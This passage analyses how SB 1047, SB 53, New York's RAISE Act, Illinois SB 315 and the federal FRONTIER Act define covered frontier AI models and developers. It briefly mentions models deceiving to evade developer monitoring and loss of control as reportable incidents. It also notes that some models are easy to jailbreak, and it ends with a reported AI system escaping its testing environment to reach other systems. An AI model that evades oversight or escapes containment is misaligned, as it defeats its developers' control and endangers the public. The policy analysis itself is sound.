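
State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while the order was still in force. He borrowed its 10^26 threshold and its description of a large computing cluster, but his bill went beyond reporting. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before training it. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical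 harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

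The bill applied these duties to "covered models", and the meaning of that term changed several times.

| Version | Which models it covered |
|---|---|
| As introduced, February 2024 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or expected to perform similarly on standard benchmarks, or similar in general capability despite a lower score on a particular benchmark |
| Passed by the Senate, May 2024 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to match a model trained with that much in 2024 |
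| Before an Assembly committee, June 2024 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final, August 2024 | The same, but fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |

The first version of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) included the words "in 2024", which could be read to mean that the compute threshold applied only to models trained that year. In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) called the words leftover language that Wiener had agreed to remove. The May version used them again, more clearly, to set the date of the performance standard.

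That standard was meant to stop the definition from going out of date. If developers in 2027 could use 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the May version of the bill would still have covered their models. But because the standard was fixed at the 2024 level, it would have covered more models every year, including many that were far from the frontier. Developers would also have had trouble applying it, because they would have had to predict, before training a model, whether it would match one trained with 10^26 operations, and no model was yet known to have used that many.

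Early drafts of SB 1047 let a developer exempt a planned model from the heaviest duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. It could do this if, for instance, the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one already known to be safe. This resembled the EU's rebuttal procedure, except that the developer made the decision itself. The June amendments removed the exemption, so a developer whose model met the definition had to fulfill all the duties even if it expected the model to be harmless.

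SB 1047 treated anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model as the developer of a new one. This threshold was the same for every covered model, unlike in the EU's later test. A model fine-tuned with less compute was a "derivative", and the bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm.

The final text of SB 1047 seems to have left a gap for cheap fine-tuning, which can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. It added the $10 million cost condition to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative as well, so a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was, read literally, neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The original developer would have had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications of any kind, which would have closed part of the gap.

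### What the cost test did

The $100 million figure began as a description of the models the bill would cover. When Wiener introduced the bill, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a model above the compute threshold would cost more than $100 million to train. The campaign site *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said such a model would be substantially more powerful than any in existence. Opponents still argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and by June the cost figure had become a legal condition.

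The main purpose of SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold was to reassure smaller companies. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the figure was "baked into the definition" and that only the legislature could change it. The committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Lacourt, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, likewise reported that no model had yet cost $100 million to train.

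At first the condition would have changed almost nothing, since the law firm Foley put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million. The two tests would have separated as computing became cheaper. The bill measured cost by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a model was covered only if its training compute exceeded the larger of two amounts:

10^26 operations, or $100 million ÷ the price of one operation

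The table below uses the same assumptions as the European cost estimates, with Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, and leaves out the bill's annual inflation adjustment.

| Price of one chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute a model needed to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $56 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $28 million | 3.6 × 10^26 |
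| $0.20 | $11 million | 8.9 × 10^26 |

A faster chip at the same hourly price would have had the same effect. Two companies could therefore have trained identical models a few years apart, and only the earlier one would have had any duties under the bill. The Institute for Law and AI points out that the May version guarded against covering too few models as methods improved, whereas the final version guarded against covering too many as prices fell.

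The cost test also limited a regulator's ability to extend the law to cheaper models. From 2027, a state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year and could raise it as far as it liked, but it could not change the $100 million minimum. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold by more than about a tenth would have brought in no more models at that price. If the agency had found that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, most of them would have stayed outside the law because they cost too little.

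Whether this was a flaw depends on the definition's purpose. A model that was cheap to train can help someone build a weapon as well as an equally capable expensive one, and more people can train one like it. The May version defined models by capability, so it would have kept covering these cheaper models. The bill had no test of company size, but the final version used a model's training cost as an indirect measure of whether its developer could pay for compliance. One defense of that choice is that by the time a given level of capability is cheap, the largest companies will have spent years finding out whether it is dangerous.

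### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a state law on the subject. He objected mostly to the bill's scope.

Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model faced strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted any threshold to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

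The executive order partly addressed the point about specialised models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data. SB 1047 copied the order's main threshold but not the biological one, though adding it would have been simple. The performance test in the bill's earlier drafts would not have been a substitute, because it measured general ability, and a system that designs toxins may have very little.

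His complaint about basic functions was weaker. The bill's tests and safeguards concerned critical harm, so it would not have regulated how a chatbot summarised an email. But a company with a large, harmless model would still have had to pay for a safety protocol and an annual audit, and after June the bill gave it no way to show that it didn't need them.

Rules based on use are also less effective against the harms this bill targeted. They can protect a hospital patient or a job applicant because hospitals and employers are easy to find and already answer to regulators. But someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan an attack won't comply with rules for high-risk uses. Wiener's bill put its duties on the developer, before training and before release, when a single company still controlled the model.

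### The sponsors' reply

Wiener responded the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair summary of the message, but the two complaints are compatible, because a rule based on size can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, given that prominent AI researchers had helped write it. He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended. He said the veto left the companies building the most powerful systems with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

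The bill's three co-sponsors replied in the same release. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats could appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's influence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned of biological weapons and of attacks on the financial system and the power grid. None of them directly addressed Newsom's claim about small models.

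SB 1047 rested on the assumptions that catastrophic danger comes from general capability and that capability grows with compute. If so, the danger will appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and a law can start with them and leave specialised tools for later. Newsom assumed that danger depends at least as much on what a model specialises in and where people use it, which makes size a poor guide. Neither the veto message nor the press release cited a comparison of small and large models, though there is now more evidence on how they compare.

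After the veto, Newsom convened a panel of experts, whose report strongly influenced Wiener's next bill, SB 53, according to Lenhart and colleagues. SB 53 became law in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the test of a model's cost with a test of its developer's revenue.

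## California, New York and Illinois: the frontier model in force as law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York replaced its original definition with California's. Illinois copied California's definition and also requires outside audits.

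### Four definitions, each built on the last

Whether SB 53 applies to a company depends on four definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full:

- A foundation model has a broad training data set, a design meant for "generality of output", and the ability to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
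- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The first definition resembles the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, but it matters much less. The EU had to separate general models from narrow ones carefully, because providers of every general model have duties there. In California the question arises only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and few companies would spend around $100 million on a model that does one thing. The distinction might matter for a very large model that only drives cars.

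The count includes integer operations because a developer could otherwise stay under the 10^26 threshold by doing some of the training arithmetic in whole numbers. It also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. The text does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

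A company can become a frontier developer before it has a frontier model. For example, it qualifies on the day it starts a training run that it expects to take 2 × 10^26 operations.

The revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates from all lines of business. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under common control with it. A laboratory with no sales of its own is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company earns enough from advertising. Investors who do not control the laboratory are not affiliates. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from such investors but has $20 million in revenue can train a frontier model without becoming a large frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in March becomes a large frontier developer the following January.

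These definitions apply regardless of what a model can do. SB 53 separately defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This definition determines which dangers a covered developer has to assess. It doesn't affect whether the developer is covered, so a harmless model above the threshold is still a frontier model.

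A model's rank among other models does not matter either. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 2025 will still be a frontier model in 2035, however far it has fallen behind, unless the legislature changes the definition.

### Basic duties and heavier ones

The law divides its duties between the two kinds of developer.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
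| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
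| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports | No | Yes |

A basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company that already publishes a system card, the document that many developers release with a new model, can put the information there.

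The frontier AI framework takes much more work, because a large frontier developer has to describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does if they have, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The state does not prescribe a particular standard for any of these. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

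Published summaries disagree about which duties apply to the lower tier. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large frontier developers, while National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) applies it to all frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* includes risk-assessment summaries in every developer's transparency report. The table follows the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyzes the bill as amended on 5 September, shortly before it passed. That analysis applies incident reporting to all frontier developers and risk summaries only to large ones.

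Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few events qualify as incidents. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. In Europe, the AI Office counts the theft of an upper-tier model's parameters as a reportable incident in itself.

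The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report has broken the law but faces no fine under this provision. Its safety staff can still sue over retaliation. In practice, compliance by smaller developers depends on their willingness to follow the law, or at least on their concern for their reputation.

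### The governor's panel and its four kinds of threshold

The revenue test came out of a debate that followed the SB 1047 veto. Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the results in June. It takes no position on any bill but considers how a law should choose whom to cover.

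Bommasani and colleagues weighed four kinds of threshold. A threshold can be based on the developer, such as its size; the cost of building the model, such as training compute; the model's own properties, such as its benchmark scores; or the model's impact on the world, such as its number of users. They call thresholds often imperfect but necessary. They advise policymakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a threshold, since a disclosure rule and a requirement for outside assessments may need to cover different companies.

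SB 53 uses the first two kinds of criteria, measuring developer size by revenue and training cost by compute. The EU's criteria for designating an upper-tier model cover every kind except developer size. A model with a hundred million users and modest training compute could therefore enter the EU's upper tier but fall outside California's law. A small company with a very large model would be exempt from California's heavier duties but not from the EU's.

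The governor's experts, Bommasani and colleagues, also defined the frontier differently from the law California enacted. They describe frontier models as the most capable foundation models and give eight examples from March 2025. One is Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) identifies as the first model to pass the statutory threshold of 10^26 operations. Another is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is far below that threshold. It has about 32 billion parameters, and by the usual formula, a model of that size would need some 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

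They recommended that the law include a way to change its numerical thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric they use. The bill had such a mechanism in July 2025, but the legislature weakened it before the final vote.

### How the bill narrowed

SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener added its main duties in July 2025, announcing them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for its 16 July hearing, describes a bill that regulated one class of company, the "large developer". The term covered anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

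The committee proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to exempt smaller start-ups. By September the figure had risen to $500 million, but the final bill put companies below it in a lower tier instead of exempting them entirely. The table shows the effect on three companies of different sizes, each of which has trained one model above 10^26 operations.

| | Bill of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Final law |
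|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| Revenue of $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Smaller foundation models made by the $2 billion company | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The company with $300 million gained most from the higher figure. The smallest had more to do than under the committee's July proposal, but far less than under the bill the committee had received.

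The change in the last row of the table did the most to reduce the number of covered models. Under the July version, a developer with one model above the compute threshold also had duties for its other foundation models, and its safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law limits the duties to frontier models, so each model has to pass the threshold by itself. If a company trains a flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a small model with 10^24, the July version would have covered the small model, but the final law does not. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents with such models but does not require it.

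The legislature also changed who could update the definition. Under the July bill, the Attorney General would have defined "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and revised the definition every year. The bill's conditions were that a company should be able to tell before training whether the rule would cover it, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The Attorney General could have stopped using compute if a better measure became available.

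However, a regulation under that power could apply only to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that poorer companies, or companies well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could only send the legislature a proposal. It could therefore have kept the definition focused on the leading companies but could not have extended it to cheap and dangerous models from other developers.

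Under the final law, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and only the legislature can change them, by passing a new statute. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's thresholds itself, subject to objection. In November 2026, weeks before the first recommendations were due, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices facing California.

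Legislators acknowledged in one of the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

The bill's duties shrank along with its scope. The committee attributed the changes to concerns from the bill's opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The July version would have required companies to report the theft of a model's parameters even if it hurt no one, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time that New York's bill had a similar trigger. The July version would also have required companies to publish their assessments of the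 risks from internal use, which no major developer then did, but companies now send the state confidential summaries instead.

One change, however, expanded the dangers that covered companies must assess. The July bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the figure to 50. This change did not bring any additional companies under the law.

### Does fine-tuning someone else's frontier model count?

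SB 53 counts later modifications towards the 10^26 threshold, so it could cover the many companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters. A start-up then fine-tunes the model with another 10^22 operations, which costs about $11,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier. Is the start-up now a frontier developer?

The modified model appears to be a frontier model. Its compute total, slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations, includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, and the definition does not require one company to have done both. A start-up that had specialised the model for a single job, such as reading X-rays, could argue that the result was no longer a foundation model because it was no longer designed for generality of output. A start-up that had made a better general chatbot could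 not make that argument.

But a person who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer only if the person also "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that the person's own use has to meet it. The start-up used 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the required amount, so on that reading it is not a frontier developer.

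Counting only the start-up's own operations is the more natural reading, though there is an argument for adding the laboratory's. The condition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the compute from the original run, and the start-up would easily meet the threshold if that compute counted. But the words "the person has used" would then add nothing, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would satisfy them automatically. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The legislature's finding about smaller companies also supports the natural reading, since a law that already covered every $11,000 fine-tune would hardly need to be extended to reach those companies.

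Even on the broader reading, the start-up would owe only the basic duties. But if a bank with $20 billion in revenue did the same fine-tuning, that reading would make it a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular reports, or face penalties of up to $1 million.

The natural reading leaves a gap of its own, which shows up when the original model is just below the threshold.

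| Case | Total compute | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the modifier a frontier developer? Natural reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up adds 10^22 to another company's model of 2 × 10^26 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company adds 3 × 10^25 to another company's model of 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company adds 3 × 10^25 to its own model of 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

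In the second case, on the natural reading, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer. The first company stopped below the threshold and the second never used enough compute to reach it, so neither owes a transparency report. Anderljung and colleagues had warned about this loophole, and SB 53 does not close it, because it imposes no lighter duties below the threshold. The law also combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute, so a corporate group might try to split a training run between two subsidiaries. The Attorney General would presumably argue that the parent had trained the whole model.

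The original developer remains responsible for some of what happens to its model. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. A large laboratory that publishes a frontier model's parameters should therefore consider what people could do with modified copies when it assesses risk. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring original developers to take reasonable care that most such copies did not cause critical harm.

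On the natural reading, SB 53's threshold for modifiers is higher than the EU's or SB 1047's. A company that modified the laboratory's model would become its provider in the EU after using about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original compute. Under SB 1047 it would have become the developer of a covered model after 3 × 10^25, provided the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under SB 53 it becomes a frontier developer at 10^26. New York and Illinois will have the same wording problem to the extent that they copied California's text.

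### New York before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with its own scope clause, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. New York governors can negotiate substantial changes with the legislature, called chapter amendments, as a condition of signing a bill. Hochul signed the bill in December, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its definitions with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

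The version the legislature passed used California's compute threshold and added a $100 million spending threshold. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as the minimum compute cost of a covered model. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a test of the developer, saying the Act applied only to companies that had spent at least that much on compute. The two descriptions give the same result for a company with a single frontier model. The Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model.

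New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, was stricter than California's SB 53 for the developers it covered. It gave them 72 hours to report an incident, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no comparable ban. These differences gave SB 53's industry critics good reason to prefer that New York follow California's law.

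Each change to the definition moved the boundary in a different direction.

Removing the cost floor extended the Act to more models. As with SB 1047, a floor set in dollars exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. At $1 per chip-hour, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $67 million. The amended Act covers that model, which the original would have exempted.

The original definition could cover a small model distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed distilled models from the definition, so such a model is covered only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

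Replacing the original Act's spending test with California's $500 million revenue test removed some companies from the large-developer category and added others. A laboratory with billions from investors, no sales and a $150 million training run was a large developer under the original Act but is not a large frontier developer under the revenue test. An established company with $10 billion in sales that trained a frontier model for $67 million was outside the original Act and is now a large frontier developer.

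The first of these changes may have little effect, because the companies that train such models tend to spend far more than $100 million anyway. Dropping distilled models from the definition is likely to matter more, since many of the models people use are smaller versions of a flagship. The amendments did not settle how dangerous these smaller models can be, but they gave New York a definition that companies had already learned to apply in California.

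### Illinois adds audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The act covers the same frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers as California's law, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

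Audits address the main complaint about SB 53, which is that publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check. Enforcement there depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

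An Illinois auditor will check whether a company has complied with its own safety framework. The company will publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The audit should catch a company that promised a test and skipped it, but it may do less about a company that promised very little, because the auditor checks only against the framework the company wrote.

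The duties start in two stages, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* sets out:

| From | Duties in Illinois |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | File annual disclosure statements on corporate identity, ownership and contacts; make no material misrepresentation about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish frameworks and transparency reports; undergo annual audits; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; protect whistleblowers |

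Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, three times California's maximum. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the bill and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. A large company that already works with outside evaluators may find an audit easier to accept than a third definition of which developers must be audited.

Other states have started to follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing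 and incident reporting, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

### Which companies are covered

Under California's SB 53, a company works out for itself whether it is a frontier developer, whereas the EU requires providers of upper-tier models to notify the Commission. California's definitions therefore produce no official list. Outsiders have to estimate how much compute each model took, often from indirect evidence, because many developers no longer publish the figure.

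These estimates have changed quickly. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon. By the summer of 2026, law firms were listing more developers, and Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the Illinois law could affect.

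The revenue test makes little difference to this group. All of Google's and Meta's revenue counts, including the advertising that brings in most of it. The law adds the revenue of other companies Musk controls to xAI's, so xAI's own sales matter less than an independent start-up's would. OpenAI seems to expect the laws to apply to it. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

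According to an analysis published on Mondaq, the laws apply to all developers whose models are available to users in the three states, wherever they are based. A Chinese or French company with a model above the threshold would have the same duties as a Californian one.

By available estimates, the best-known foreign developers nonetheless fell outside the law because their models were below the compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues put Mistral AI and Cohere below it. Singer and Phillips-Robins did the same for DeepSeek's models in October 2025, and added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. That finding is evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models could help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, the kind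 of danger these laws address. Even so, it is not obvious that the laws should exclude a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

The Illinois disclosure statements may make it easier to establish which developers the law covers. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must file one with the state every year and pay a fee, so officials will at least know which companies consider themselves covered.

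## Congress: size tests based on spending, and a line that can only rise

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but a detailed bill is before the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. It would replace much of what California, New York and Illinois require with one set of national duties. The bill uses the states' compute threshold but sorts developers by their spending on AI as well as their revenue. It would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them.

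### The model test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines foundation models and frontier models much as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The printed bill gives the figure as "10✖26". If the cross means multiplication, the threshold is 260 operations, which every modern model would exceed. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives 10^26, so the printed figure is presumably a typo that Congress would fix before a vote.

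The federal bill's definition of a frontier developer also resembles California's, and it is similarly unclear whether it covers a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The question matters more under the federal bill because it would fine developers of any size, by up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, while California's fines apply only to large developers.

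### Three tiers of developer

Every frontier developer is in at least the lowest tier. The two higher tiers depend on what the developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million, and | at least $1 billion |
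| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion, and | at least $10 billion |

Developers would have to check these totals on the first day of each month. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any AI, regardless of how the company accounts for that cost. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for both kinds of work would have to split the cost of those chips between the two.

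The federal definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a court that read it literally would not count a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The laboratory could then leave its parent's advertising revenue out of the calculation. California counts both direct and indirect owners, and the federal drafters probably meant to do the same.

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

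| Duty | Frontier | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have an outside auditor check compliance with the framework every year | No | Yes | Yes |
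| Send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register every year and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retain a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | No | No | Yes |

The last duty addresses a weakness of the Illinois audits, which check a company only against its own promises. A licensed verifier would assess whether the promises are good enough and report at least every six months. The bill's standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

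Even developers in the lowest tier would have to report more than California requires. Theft of a frontier model's parameters and loss of control of a model would both count as incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Under Secretary would also publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders would know which companies consider themselves large.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to distilled models, meaning those later trained largely on its outputs. The bill's ordinary duties leave out distilled models unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves, but an emergency order could cover them. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them,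 so it would not stop an unconnected company from distilling the model.

### What "both" does to a laboratory without revenue

Suppose a laboratory has spent $6 billion on AI over three years and has not sold anything. It has spent six times the amount required for the large tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because it fails the revenue test. It doesn't need a framework, an auditor or registration, and it doesn't have to tell the government about risks from internal use. If it never gives outsiders access to its model, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report, because that duty begins with deployment. It would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary could still suspend its model, but the government would have few ways of learning that the model was dangerous before something went wrong.

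The revenue floor is low enough to limit this problem. It averages less than $17 million a year, so a laboratory that started selling access to a leading model would probably pass it within months. With the law fully in force, the laboratory would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

The purpose of the revenue floor is less clear. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said that tying coverage to substantial research investment would spare smaller innovators from red tape, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The spending test already does this. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the revenue floor affects only companies that have already spent $1 billion, which can afford an auditor.

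A better defence is that a company without customers exposes fewer people to its models, but a model can cause harm before it has any customers. In the same press release, another sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached other systems.

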